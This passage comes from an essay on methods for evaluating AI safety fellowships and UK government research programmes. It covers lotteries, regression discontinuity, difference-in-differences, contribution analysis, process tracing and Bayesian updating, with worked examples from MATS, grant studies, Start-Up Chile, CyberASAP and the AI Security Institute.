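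However, the commenter was too optimistic in expecting extremely good data from a single cohort. Even if MATS filled all 120 places by lottery from 240 applicants, it could only reliably detect an effect of 18 percentage points or more. Effects on rare outcomes are even harder to detect. If MATS doubled the share of people who start a research organisation from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each arm to detect the change. A small lottery in every cohort would be more useful than one fully randomised cohort and would disturb mentors less. It would still provide little evidence about founders, whom the staff member considers among MATS's most important results.

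The commenter who proposed the trial conceded that it would be harsh on the best applicants, who could lose a place by chance at a critical point in their careers. Another participant replied that a lottery can be fair if the ranking is mostly noise and the organisers explain the rules in advance, and that it may also reduce reviewers' biases.

The objection is strong for applicants who clearly stand out, but much weaker near the threshold. A lottery there keeps the number of places the same, but gives a 50% chance both to some people who would have been certain to get in and to some who would have had no chance. Applicants could reasonably accept this if they knew about it before they applied. Another suggestion in the discussion was to assign applicants randomly to one of two programmes, so that nobody is turned away. This would show which programme is better, but not whether either is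 better than no programme.

The participant who defended lotteries also suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had passed selection and lost the draw, so that employers would know they had met the same standard as the winners. If these losers got jobs as quickly as the fellows, the fellowship's main contribution to hiring would probably be its selection process, which costs far less than ten weeks of stipends and mentoring.

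## Comparing admitted applicants with those narrowly rejected

Organisers have to plan a lottery before a cohort starts, and many would rather choose their participants themselves. But a programme that admits its highest-scoring applicants has already run something like a lottery among those near the threshold. If a fellowship takes everyone with 80 marks or more, the applicants who scored 79 and 80 are probably about equally good, and a slightly more generous reviewer would have admitted both. An evaluator can look up and compare what the two groups did next, even for cohorts that finished years ago. None of the programmes in the 2026 audit had published such a comparison.

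### How regression discontinuity works

Narrowly rejected applicants are still slightly weaker, on average, than admitted ones. Regression discontinuity accounts for this by using the applicants' scores. Suppose an evaluator finds out which applicants work in AI safety 18 months after the decision, and plots the share who do against their score. Among rejected applicants, the share rises by one percentage point per mark, since stronger applicants are more likely to find another way into the field, and it reaches 40% just below the admission threshold of 80. Among admitted applicants, it rises at the same rate but starts at 50%. Applicants who score 79.9 are about as able as those who score 80 but don't get a place, so the 10-percentage-point jump is the fellowship's effect on people at the threshold.

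In symbols, let X be the score and c the threshold. As before, Y1 and Y0 are a person's outcomes with and without the programme, and Y is the outcome the evaluator observes. Then

E[Y1 − Y0 | X = c] = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The right-hand side is the average outcome just above the threshold minus the average just below it. The equation holds if the averages of Y1 and Y0 both change smoothly with the score at c. Admitted and rejected applicants can differ overall by any amount, provided that nothing except admission changes abruptly at the threshold.

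Few applicants score exactly 80, so the evaluator fits a line on each side, using everyone within some distance h of the threshold:

Y = a + τD + b(X − c) + dD(X − c) + error

Here D is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, a is the expected outcome just below the threshold, τ is the jump at the threshold, b is the slope below it, and d is the change in slope above it. In the example, a is 40, τ is 10, b is 1 and d is 0.

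A large h brings in more people but relies more on the lines being straight, and a straight line fitted to a curve can produce a jump where there is none. Evaluators should therefore show the result for several values of h. Because they must also estimate the slopes, this design needs about four times as many people as a lottery to detect the same effect if scores are evenly spread.

The biggest threat to this comparison is a reviewer raising the score of an applicant they like, for example from 78 to a threshold of 80. If this happens often, reviewers' favourites will be found just above the threshold but not just below it. The usual check is the McCrary test, which compares the number of applicants just above the threshold with the number just below. Many applicants on 80 and 81 and a gap at 78 and 79 would suggest that someone has adjusted the scores. The test needs scores rather than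 ranks, because each rank has one applicant however the reviewers arrived at it. It also can't detect whether a committee set the threshold after seeing the list in order to admit someone it wanted.

Evaluators also check for jumps in facts that predate the decision, such as whether applicants had already published research. A fellowship can't change what people did before they applied, so a jump there means the two sides differed from the start. Evaluators can also look for jumps at 75 or 85 marks, where there should be none.

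### Grants for young scientists

Grant-making bodies are the best-studied precedent because they have used scores and thresholds for decades. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. The funder applied a hard threshold, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

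| Later outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. Later success did not differ significantly between other neighbouring ranks, such as the two highest-ranked losers and the next two, so it is hard to attribute the winners' advantage to ability alone.

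Part of the gap arose because narrow losers stopped competing. Of those who did apply for a mid-career grant, 25% (10 in 40) won one. At that success rate, 15% of the narrow winners would have won a grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers, because the winners applied more often. Applying more often therefore explains about 5 points of the 16-point gap, or about 8 using the winners' success rate. The rest reflects the winners' higher success rate when they applied.

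However, Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations. The grant changed people's careers without measurably changing their research. An AI safety fellowship could do the same, because employers may treat it as a mark of quality and fellows may gain the confidence to apply for jobs. Evaluators who looked only at job placements could not distinguish such a fellowship from one that made its fellows better researchers.

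The Dutch result may also be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a preprint, repeats the comparison with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of early losers. Among those closest to the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%, and there was about a 9% chance that the winners had no real advantage. Most of the 11-point difference in the full sample was therefore due to selection. A fellowship that compared its alumni with everyone it had rejected could easily make an error of this size. But most of these funders had no strict cutoff, so the preprint's estimate rests on stronger assumptions than the Dutch one.

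In 2019, Wang and colleagues reported that narrow losers who applied again went on to produce more highly cited work than narrow winners, which seemed to show that failure had helped them. The preprint's analysis suggests instead that losers with well-cited work were more likely to apply again. An evaluator who followed only the rejected applicants who reapplied to a fellowship or kept in touch with its staff would make the same mistake and probably underestimate the fellowship's effect.

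### An accelerator with two thresholds

A business accelerator resembles a research fellowship more closely than a grant does, because it takes a cohort for a few months and gives them money, desks and advice. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied 3,258 applicants to Start-Up Chile, a government programme that offered about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. Three to five randomly assigned judges scored each application, and the programme generally took the top 100 in each round.

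The threshold was far from strict. Some successful applicants declined, and officials sometimes preferred a younger company further down the list. Ranking above the threshold raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. In such cases evaluators use a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides one jump by another:

effect of taking part = jump in outcome / jump in participation

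This is the same calculation as for a trial that randomises encouragement, and the result applies only to applicants whose participation depended on which side of the threshold they were on. If companies just above the threshold had been 3 percentage points more likely to survive, the estimated effect of taking part would have been 3/0.16, or about 19 points. Dividing by 0.16 also multiplies any error in the 3-point difference by about six.

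Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that the money and office space helped companies raise funds, grow or survive. However, the study could have missed a modest effect of the accelerator, both because of that multiplication and because only 2.6% of applicants had raised money from specialist investors, according to web records.

Two months into the programme, participants could compete for a place in a "school", which provided monthly meetings with staff and industry experts, introductions and publicity. Staff rarely accepted anyone who scored below 3.6 in a pitching competition, though this was not a formal rule. Reaching that score raised the chance of a place by about 52 percentage points. This gave a much firmer basis for estimating the school's effect, even with only 276 competitors. The school roughly tripled the money companies raised, from about $37,000 to $112,000, and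 doubled their staff from 0.9 to 1.8 employees.

One check of the companies' backgrounds failed, because those scoring above 3.6 were more likely to have raised money before they joined, mostly from family and friends. Adjusting for this did not change the results, but companies whose founders have richer friends and family might differ in other ways too. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

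The second threshold is a useful model for AI safety programmes because it isolates the effect of one part of a programme among people already admitted. MATS could study its extension this way if it scores the fellows who apply for one. As with ARENA, though, it would be hard to separate the effect of teaching from that of reputation. Start-Up Chile publicly advertised the companies in its school, so investors may have responded to the advertising.

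### Near-miss comparisons and difference-in-differences

A programme with 15 places has too few applicants near its admission threshold to fit a separate regression line on each side. It can still compare the applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected, ignoring the scores within each group. This assumes that the two groups would have done equally well without the programme, which is a stronger assumption than regression discontinuity requires and is usually slightly false.

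In the example with the jump of 10 points, if scores are evenly spread, comparing everyone within 10 marks of the threshold gives double the true effect. The admitted applicants average 85 marks and 55% of them are in the field, while the rejected applicants average 75 marks and 35% of them are, a difference of 20 points. Within two marks of the threshold, the figures are 51% and 39%. That difference of 12 points is nearly right, but only a fifth of the people remain. A near-miss comparison therefore tends to overstate the programme's effect, so it is a bad sign for the programme if even this comparison shows no advantage in a reasonably large group.

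Difference-in-differences uses measurements from before and after the programme:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the programme. If participants' time on safety research rises from 5 to 20 hours a week, while the comparison group's rises from 2 to 10, the estimated effect is 15 − 8 = 7 hours a week.

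For career programmes, that assumption is often doubtful. People apply to a fellowship when they have decided to change direction, so their careers would have changed more than those of non-applicants even without it. Rejected applicants are a better comparison group because they had made the same decision. But if nobody in either group worked in AI safety when they applied, both "before" figures are zero, and the method gives the same answer as subtracting one group's final figure from the other's.

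Fodor and Tidmarsh used difference-in-differences to study EAGxAustralia, an effective altruism conference they helped organise in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees beforehand and again about six months later, and asked the same questions of people who had not attended, mostly from the movement's mailing list and Facebook groups. About 42% dropped out between the surveys, leaving 78 people.

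The groups were very different before the conference. Attendees had been to an average of 5.7 effective altruism events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that the attendees included more students and the comparison group more people in established careers. There is no reason to expect involvement to change at the same rate among students as among people in established careers.

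Of 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant difference. Attendees' donations barely changed, while the comparison group's fell by an average of A$1,263. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe the conference prevented a similar fall among attendees. Their first survey covered six months that included the end of the Australian tax year, when some people make their only donation, but the second did not. Without three large donors, the difference fell to A$341 and was no longer significant.

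The lack of other effects is useful evidence against large changes in most attendees, but weak evidence against smaller ones. A commenter calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect equivalent to about a fifth of attendees moving up one level on a scale of how recently they had done something. The measures also suited newcomers better than committed members, because someone who already attends every event can't attend more, but might still meet a collaborator and switch to better work.

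Fodor and Tidmarsh recommend that a larger conference take about 60 borderline applicants and admit half at random. With 30 people in each group, the comparison could detect only a very large effect, but the groups would at least be comparable. The study also tried to include people who were accepted but didn't come, since they had passed the same selection as the attendees, but one conference had too few of them. A fellowship could also compare its fellows with people who turned down a place, though some of them do so because they have a job.

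### The 2026 proposal for AI safety programmes

The audit proposed a regression discontinuity study that programmes could begin with data they already hold. Staff would take the scores from past application rounds and look up what applicants on either side of the threshold were doing 18 months after the decision. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety, with publications as the secondary outcome.

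Evaluators would find both outcomes in public career records and conference proceedings instead of asking applicants. When Start-Up Chile surveyed everyone who had applied, 9% responded, whereas 72% responded to a later survey of participants alone. An AI safety programme that relied on questionnaires would probably hear from most of its alumni but very few of the applicants it rejected.

The commenter who suggested randomising MATS warned that a programme could run the analysis privately and share its data only if the result was flattering. The audit's author recommends publishing the outcome definitions and the planned analysis, with a date, before anyone sees the data. However, a published plan can't prove that nobody has already seen the data. It would be safer if several programmes promised their data in advance and an outsider looked up the applicants' outcomes.

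The author also wants the person who classifies careers not to know who took part. Alumni list the fellowship on their profiles, so someone else would first have to remove any mention of it and of any extension. The study also needs a rule about how to count extensions. A MATS fellow who takes the full 12-month extension could still be on MATS's funding, or only just off it, 18 months after being offered a place. Counting that as a job would credit the programme with employing its own fellows.

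Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so the proposal is to pool programmes. An evaluator could subtract each programme's threshold from its scores and divide by the spread of scores in that round, so that zero always means the threshold and one unit the same relative distance from it. With ten cohorts and 60 people on each side of the threshold, the evaluator could detect an effect of about 16 percentage points. The result would be an average across programmes, so a funder could not use it to decide between ARENA and MATS.

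The data are also less ready than the proposal suggests. On MATS's empirical track, the composite score only decides which applicants the mentors see. Someone who scores just above the cutoff probably has little chance of an offer, so passing it hardly changes the chance of taking part. MATS would do better to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the next on that mentor's list, and pool the results across mentors, much as Bol and colleagues pooled competitions.

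Applicants submitted their details to be considered for a place, not for research on their careers. According to the audit, programmes therefore need either fresh consent or a legitimate-interests assessment, in which a British or European organisation justifies using personal data without consent. Analysts should see codes instead of names and should not report on individuals. Asking past applicants for consent could bias the comparison, because people who have a grievance or have left the field may refuse. For future rounds, the audit suggests adding a consent box to the application form, so that applicants choose before they know the decision and rejection cannot affect who agrees.

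### How much the scores can tell

The proposal relies on applicants near the threshold being hard to tell apart. One small dataset gives an idea of how hard. A senior researcher retrospectively rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on how promising each had seemed at first and how promising they seemed later. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. Of the two strongest performers, one had first seemed "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

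Suppose two applicants' ratings start half a point apart. If the changes in their ratings are independent and normally distributed with that standard deviation, the lower-rated applicant has about a 40% chance of ending up ahead. For a gap of two points, the chance is about 15%. Scores are therefore nearly useless for ranking applicants a small gap apart but still informative when the gap is large, so a near-miss comparison should include only applicants near the threshold.

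These figures are rough. Some of the researchers will have improved or got worse, so the changes are not all error. But people tend to remember having been right, which would make the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

One commenter, who had managed technical hiring in industry, described a hiring round that failed because the interviewers disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and the final score did not show this. Such disagreement may be worse in AI safety, where panels often consist of volunteers with different research interests. Programmes could measure it by comparing the marks that two reviewers gave the same application.

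Inconsistent scoring does not by itself bias a regression discontinuity. Suppose the threshold is 80, and a harsh reviewer gives a strong applicant 79 while a generous one gives a weak applicant 80. There will also be strong applicants on 80 and weak ones on 79, so random errors make the applicants on either side of the threshold more alike. Bias arises when a panel discusses the scores and then admits whom it likes, because admission no longer depends on the score. Inconsistent scoring also makes it harder to say who the applicants "at the threshold" are, especially after pooling several panels.

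Another commenter, who has rated hundreds of applicants to programmes such as ML4Good, objected that some programmes have no fixed number of places and admit everyone who meets an absolute standard, so their cutoff isn't arbitrary. But the method needs only a threshold, which an absolute standard provides. A standard fixed in advance is better than a quota set after staff have seen the list, as long as reviewers don't raise borderline applicants' scores to get them in. The commenter expects little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates and supports following up those who just miss out.

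### Marginal and average effects

The same commenter's more serious objection was that a threshold study would never compare the best participants with anyone, since nobody as good was turned down. He roughly estimated that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined.

The audit's author replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so the programme may make more difference to those it barely admits. But even if the programme has more effect on whether barely admitted applicants enter the field, it could still add more value through the outstanding ones. Suppose an outstanding fellow does work worth 20 units a year and a typical fellow does work worth 1. Bringing the outstanding fellow into the field six months early gains 10 units, while giving the typical fellow five years in the field that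 they would otherwise have spent elsewhere gains 5. A study of who has a safety job at 18 months would detect only the effect on the typical fellow, because the outstanding one would have had a job by then anyway.

Regression discontinuity, like a lottery near the threshold, suits a funder deciding whether to pay for more places. A funder deciding whether the programme should exist needs the average effect on all participants, including founders like Marius Hobbhahn. A disappointing result at the threshold would therefore be a reason not to expand the programme, but not enough reason to close it.

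Reviewers may also be worse at spotting the top three than they think. Beth Barnes, who later ran the Alignment Research Center's project on evaluating AI models, believes she probably fell short of the usual standard in the coding test for MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp she then took part in. One case doesn't show that such people are common at the threshold, but if they are, a small study could miss them, or its result could depend entirely on one of them.

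Evaluators can cover a slightly wider range of applicants by using several thresholds. If a programme admitted 60 people one year and 120 from a similar pool the next, applicants near the threshold would be of a lower standard in the second year. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* uses a statistical model to infer every applicant's quality from citations and review scores. For an applicant of average inferred quality, the model estimates a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning a grant and 29% after losing. This method covers applicants far from the threshold, but it relies on assumptions about how quality relates to scores and citations.

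### What rejected applicants do next

Rejected applicants, like those who lose an admissions lottery, may join another programme or a later cohort of the same one. With three cohorts a year, someone MATS rejects may have four more chances to get in within 18 months. The jump in outcomes at the admission threshold then shows only the advantage of getting in at the first attempt.

That may be what the funder of a single programme wants to know. To find the effect of doing any fellowship, an evaluator can use the fuzzy design, with participation in any of them as the treatment. Suppose that everyone just above the threshold does a fellowship within 18 months, as do 30% of those just below it, and that admission raises the share in the field by 7 percentage points. The effect of doing a fellowship is then 7/0.7, or 10 percentage points, assuming that the other fellowships are about as good. Pooled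 records would help, because programmes could see which of their rejected applicants had joined another programme.

Rejection itself may also do harm. The Dutch losers applied for fewer grants, and one AI safety researcher has met several people who gave up on the field after MATS or a similar programme turned them down. If 50% of admitted applicants and 40% of near-miss applicants enter the field, the threshold comparison gives an effect of 10 percentage points. But if 45% of the near-miss applicants would have entered had the fellowship never existed, only 5 of those points are a gain from running it, and the other 5 come from rejection discouraging applicants. A kind letter telling near-miss applicants how close they came might keep some of them from giving up, at almost no cost.

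Finally, applicants just above and just below the threshold often compete for the same jobs. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to a narrowly rejected applicant, the study records the fellow as working in the field and the rejected applicant as outside it, even though the programme has not made the field any larger.

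## Testing a programme's theory of change without a comparison group

Some programmes have no near-miss applicants to serve as a comparison group. Britain has one AI Security Institute, and evaluators cannot observe an otherwise identical Britain without it. A research hub at a single university poses much the same problem. Evaluators can still check whether events unfolded as the theory of change predicts, and whether some other explanation predicts the same events. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* accepts this approach, known as theory-based evaluation, and DSIT has committed to following that handbook.

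Most of the work is interviewing people and reading documents, so small organisations can afford some version of it. DSIT expects an evaluation to cost about 1% to 10% of a programme's budget, which is £3,000 to £30,000 for a bootcamp that costs £300,000 a year.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, an evaluator at Canada's Office of the Auditor General, developed contribution analysis around 2000 for government programmes that were only one of several influences on a result. Suppose a government funds a university hub to train AI safety researchers, and five years later the university has 30 such researchers, up from 5.

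The evaluator first decides on the causal question, for example whether the hub was an important reason for the increase. They then write down the theory of change, its assumptions and the rival explanations, which might be that the field was growing everywhere or that the university had hired a famous professor just before the hub opened. Next, they gather the existing evidence, such as enrolment records, and write a "contribution story", an account of how the hub led to the result.

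Sceptics challenge the story, which shows where its links are weakest. The evaluator might have records showing that the hub paid for 20 PhD students, but no evidence that those students would otherwise have studied something else. The evaluator therefore collects new evidence on that link, such as research proposals the students wrote before they had heard of the hub. Finally, the evaluator revises the story and repeats the last few steps if serious gaps remain.

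If 15 of the 20 students had originally proposed to work on computer vision, and the famous professor supervised only two of them, the hub probably contributed. If most had proposed AI safety topics from the start, the hub may have paid for research that would have happened anyway.

Mayne says a programme has contributed if its staff carried out the planned activities, the expected chain of results followed, and other influences can't account for those results on their own. The evidence on each link also helps explain why the programme worked or failed. If the students learned a lot and then all went into finance, the training worked but the assumption about their careers was wrong. The main limitation is that this method doesn't measure how much the programme contributed. The same finding could describe a hub responsible for 3 of the 25 extra researchers or one responsible for 20.

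### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, such as the outbreak of a war. An evaluator using this method takes a claim about one case, breaks it into a sequence of events, and lists the evidence those events should have left. The evaluator does the same for rival explanations before looking for any of the evidence.

A trace is informative if it is much more likely under one explanation than another. Researchers distinguish four kinds of test, which the table below illustrates with invented probabilities. In each case the evaluator starts 50% confident in the claim.

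| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 3% | 97% | 5% |

Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but passing one gives it only weak support. For example, if a fellowship led to a new organisation, the founders must have attended before they started it, but many founders of organisations unrelated to the fellowship would pass the same test. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing one does little to weaken it, because most true claims would also fail.

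Suppose two fellows start a research organisation six months after their fellowship ends. The claim is that the organisation would not exist without the fellowship. The best rival explanation is that one of the founders had already decided to start it and used the fellowship to prepare. After looking at how similar organisations began, the evaluator gives the claim a prior probability of 25%.

The founder then shows the evaluator an email she sent to a friend in the seventh week. It describes an idea that came up that day at lunch with another fellow, and she wonders whether to turn down a job to pursue it. Even if the claim is true, she might easily have told her friend in person, so the evaluator puts the chance of finding such an email at 40%. If she had already decided to start the organisation, the email would be very odd, so the chance is 5%. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

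(0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.1 / 0.1375 ≈ 73%

If the evaluator had searched the founder's emails and found nothing of the kind, the probability would have fallen only from 25% to 17%.

These figures depend on judgement. If another evaluator thought that a founder with an existing plan had a 20% chance of writing such an email, perhaps to make the story sound spontaneous, the result would be 40% instead of 73%. Evaluators should agree on the probabilities before they search, and show how the result changes over a reasonable range.

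The calculation also treats the best rival as the only one. The founders might instead have met elsewhere in a small field and started much the same organisation a year later. One MATS alumnus said something similar about the research agenda behind Timaeus. The email is just as likely in that case, because the lunch still happened. If the evaluator initially gives this possibility 15% and the existing plan 60%, the updated probability of the claim is

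0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.4) = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 53%

The email is good evidence of how the organisation began, but it doesn't show whether the founders would have met anyway. To judge that, the evaluator would need to know what else the founders had planned for that year, which other programmes had accepted them and how many friends they had in common. Process tracing is therefore more useful for explaining how an event came about than for establishing that it would not have happened otherwise.

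### Realist evaluation

The British social scientists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out realist evaluation in 1997. They argued that a programme only offers people resources and opportunities, and that its results depend on how people in different circumstances respond. An evaluator should therefore ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why. Each theory consists of a context, a mechanism and an outcome.

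The dispute about ARENA would suit this method well. The evaluator would begin by writing down competing theories:

- Able people with little engineering experience (context) learn to build and test models (mechanism), so they pass employers' technical tests (outcome).
- People with nothing impressive on their CVs gain a credential, so employers invite them to more interviews.
- People who have tried and failed to study alone gain a timetable and company, so they finish the material.

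The evaluator then collects data that can distinguish between these theories, such as participants' CVs, their earlier attempts at self-study and their results at each stage of hiring. If ARENA works mainly as a credential, people who arrive from a prestigious fellowship should gain little, and the others should get more interviews without doing better in technical tests. The evaluator also explains the theories to participants in interviews and asks them to correct anything that doesn't match their experience, then revises the theories and tests them on the next cohort.

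Realist evaluation is mainly a way to learn why a programme works, and it gives much weaker evidence of whether the programme works because it usually compares participants with each other. For example, people with unimpressive CVs might improve the most because they had the most room to improve. Randomising parts of a programme would be a stronger test of the same theories.

Splitting a cohort of 26 people into three groups also leaves too few in each for a reliable comparison. With enough contexts to choose from, an evaluator can explain almost any pattern afterwards, so the prediction for the next cohort deserves more weight than the explanation of this one.

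### Three British evaluations

The closest published examples from the British government concern programmes in cyber security research and skills, not AI safety. They are useful models because the programmes trained researchers, funded projects and tried to build up a small field.

DSIT's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2026) is an interim process evaluation of a programme at Queen's University Belfast. The government is contributing £10.4 million and the partners £4.5 million. The hub pairs academics with companies, supports 15 PhD students, offers 40 master's bursaries and commissions an annual study of Northern Ireland's cyber security industry. Steer Economic Development, a consultancy, examined monitoring records and spending, interviewed 16 people from the delivery team and related organisations, and studied two of the companies in detail.

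Steer answered ten process questions, including whether staff were delivering the programme as intended and whether the time it required was manageable. The programme was broadly on course, but the company projects had started seven or eight months late because of problems with subsidy rules. Four of the eight original companies had left, one because it had gone into administration. The hub had recruited exactly 15 PhD students, although an earlier business case had assumed that 10% to 40% would drop out. Two had withdrawn, so the hub could no longer reach its target of 15 graduates.

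Both case studies were of companies that had stayed, and both were positive. Steer treats this evidence as provisional and plans to interview companies that left, which are more likely to know what went wrong.

Steer has left the impact evaluation to later reports, but it already considers the target of 150 jobs optimistic. One participating company, Controlsoft, announced 27 jobs in Belfast only four months after joining, so it may already have been planning them. Arqit, which took over another participant, said that the participant's work with the hub was a significant factor in choosing Belfast for a new development office. An evaluator could investigate that claim by asking Arqit which other cities it had considered.

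The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) from UKRI, the main public funder of British research, covers Digital Security by Design. The programme began with £70 million of government money and developed processors that protect a computer's memory from a common class of security flaw. RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, evaluated it in stages from 2020.

RSM and UKRI decided at the outset that a comparison group was not feasible, because each part of the programme would fund few projects and rejected applicants were unlikely to do comparable work. RSM also concluded from early interviews that the industry would not have produced such hardware by itself. This assumption about the counterfactual needed testing, because researchers at Cambridge had already spent ten years on the technology and had been working with the chip designer Arm since 2014. Progress might have continued without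 the programme, though more slowly.

RSM therefore used contribution analysis, drawing on project records, publications and interviews. It found good evidence for the early links in the theory of change. Arm delivered a working prototype, the programme supported 54 master's and doctoral degrees against a target of 30, and private companies invested £238 million against a target of £117 million.

A later step in the theory of change failed. Arm was meant to build the technology into its standard designs, from which it would spread to mobile phones, but updating all the existing software would have cost too much. Cheaper chips for industrial equipment and other connected devices now seem the more likely route, partly because of work that Microsoft began. No commercial product was available when RSM finished its evaluation, so it could not assess the effect on cyber attacks.

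Contribution analysis is most useful in a case like this, because a funder can see which assumption failed. But the case also shows how hard it can be to establish that a theory of change has failed altogether. If adoption by any route counts as success and has no deadline, no result could count against the programme. Evaluators can prevent this by specifying in advance what would count as failure at each link, and by what date.

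Of the 25 people RSM interviewed in the final round, 21 had received funding from the programme and only two were external experts. Recipients know the projects best, but they have good reasons to praise their funder whether or not the money made a difference. Their praise is therefore only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence that the programme made a difference, however many of them offer it.

### Bayesian updating in the CyberASAP evaluation

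DSIT's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025), also by RSM, covers process, impact and value for money, and applies Bayes' rule in an appendix. CyberASAP helps academics turn cyber security research into products and companies. RSM used monitoring data, interviews, case studies and two surveys with 56 respondents in total, and acknowledges that the low response rate weakens its evidence.

In the process evaluation, RSM found that staff had delivered the programme as intended. The outside obstacle participants mentioned most often was their own universities' policies and procedures.

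The value-for-money evaluation estimates that the companies have created 76 additional jobs, which now add £8.89 million a year to the economy. RSM reports a ratio of about 6.35 to 1 between this output and the programme's annual cost, but the jobs come from several years of spending. A year's output is worth about 80p for every pound of the full £11.2 million spent, in 2024/25 prices. That could still be a good return if the jobs last.

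For the impact evaluation, RSM tested four claims. It gave each one a prior probability of 50%, rated the strength of several strands of evidence, and converted the ratings into probabilities. RSM gave "strong" evidence a 75% chance of appearing if the claim was true. If it also rated the programme's contribution "strong", it gave the evidence only a 25% chance of appearing if the claim was false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the Bayes factor, which is 3 in this case. RSM then multiplied the factors for all the strands.

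| Claim: CyberASAP contributes to | Probability after updating |
|---|---|
| Skills to develop a viable product | 94% |
| Skills and confidence to start a company | 92% |
| Attracting investment | 98% |
| High company survival rates | 79% |

These figures are much too precise for the evidence behind them. Multiplying Bayes factors is valid only if the strands are independent once we know whether the claim is true. RSM's strands rely heavily on the same surveys and interviews, so an enthusiastic group of respondents would raise several of the factors at once. For the claim about products, the three factors are 3, 2.31 and 2.4, which multiply to 16.6. If the three strands amount to one strong piece of evidence, the probability is 75%, not 94%.

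The scale also has no rating below "moderate", which multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5. No rating can therefore lower a claim's probability, and three moderate ones raise it from 50% to 77%. One strand of evidence that RSM counts in favour of the claim about starting companies is that some academics licensed their technology instead of starting a company.

RSM also used outside data to compare CyberASAP's companies with other university companies. It found that 59% of CyberASAP's companies had raised substantial investment, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. RSM considered this comparison fair, but not one with all academics, since people apply to CyberASAP because they have something to sell. The selection effect applies here too, because CyberASAP selects its teams and about half drop out before the second phase. The remaining teams would probably attract more investment than average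 even if the training were useless.

RSM used programme records to estimate that 86% of the companies had survived, compared with a baseline of 65% for university companies. But in its own survey, 35% of respondents' businesses had stopped trading, which implies survival no better than the baseline. Using the survey figure would reduce the Bayes factor for the survival evidence to 1, but the claim that CyberASAP contributes to high survival would still have a probability of 73%.

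RSM describes the evidence for three of the claims as resembling a smoking gun, mainly because participants, investors and university staff said the programme had been crucial. A smoking gun is evidence that would rarely appear if the claim were false. But people often say that programmes they took part in or helped to run were crucial, so these statements do not meet that standard.

A comparison group may also have been possible. CyberASAP received 305 applications and supported just over 170 projects, which led to 34 companies, or about one for every five. RSM already used Companies House, the public register of British companies, and could have looked up the rejected applicants there. If one in five of them had also started a company, that would have seriously weakened the claim that CyberASAP leads to more companies.

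### Evaluating the UK AI Security Institute

DSIT commissioned an initial process and impact evaluation of the AI Security Institute (AISI), covering its first two years. The evaluators were to report by early 2026 on how well the organisation had matured and on its early influence on research, the growth of the field and international agreement. DSIT does not appear to have published the results. Public accounts of AISI's achievements seem to come mainly from its own leaders.

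Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, review its first twelve months in *Our First Year*. They report that AISI had evaluated 16 AI models and released Inspect, its software for running such tests, which other governments and some leading AI developers now use. It also staffed an international scientific review of AI safety, funded research into systemic risks and offered a bounty for new tests. By then, ten similar institutes belonged to an international network, and 16 companies had made safety commitments at a summit the UK co-hosted in Seoul.

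Most of these are activities and outputs. For AISI's theory of change to hold, governments or developers must learn something new from the tests and then act on it. The count of sixteen evaluations doesn't show whether any of them changed a decision. Other governments may have set up institutes because of Britain's example, or because they had the same worries about AI.

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) comes closer to reporting outcomes. Beaumont, AISI's director, reports that it had tested more than 30 models and that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities in their safeguards against biological misuse. He also credits AISI with helping to fix critical vulnerabilities.

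An evaluator could trace several of these fixes individually. One hoop test is whether the developer made the change after AISI reported the problem. A message from an engineer saying that AISI's report prompted the change would be close to a smoking gun. The main rival explanation is that the developer's own testers had already found the same flaw, or would have found it before anyone exploited it. Ilott and Leung note that AISI can't publish all its results because some are sensitive, so the evaluator would need access to confidential records at both organisations. The evaluator should choose the cases at random from all the vulnerabilities AISI had reported, because its staff would naturally suggest the ones that went best.

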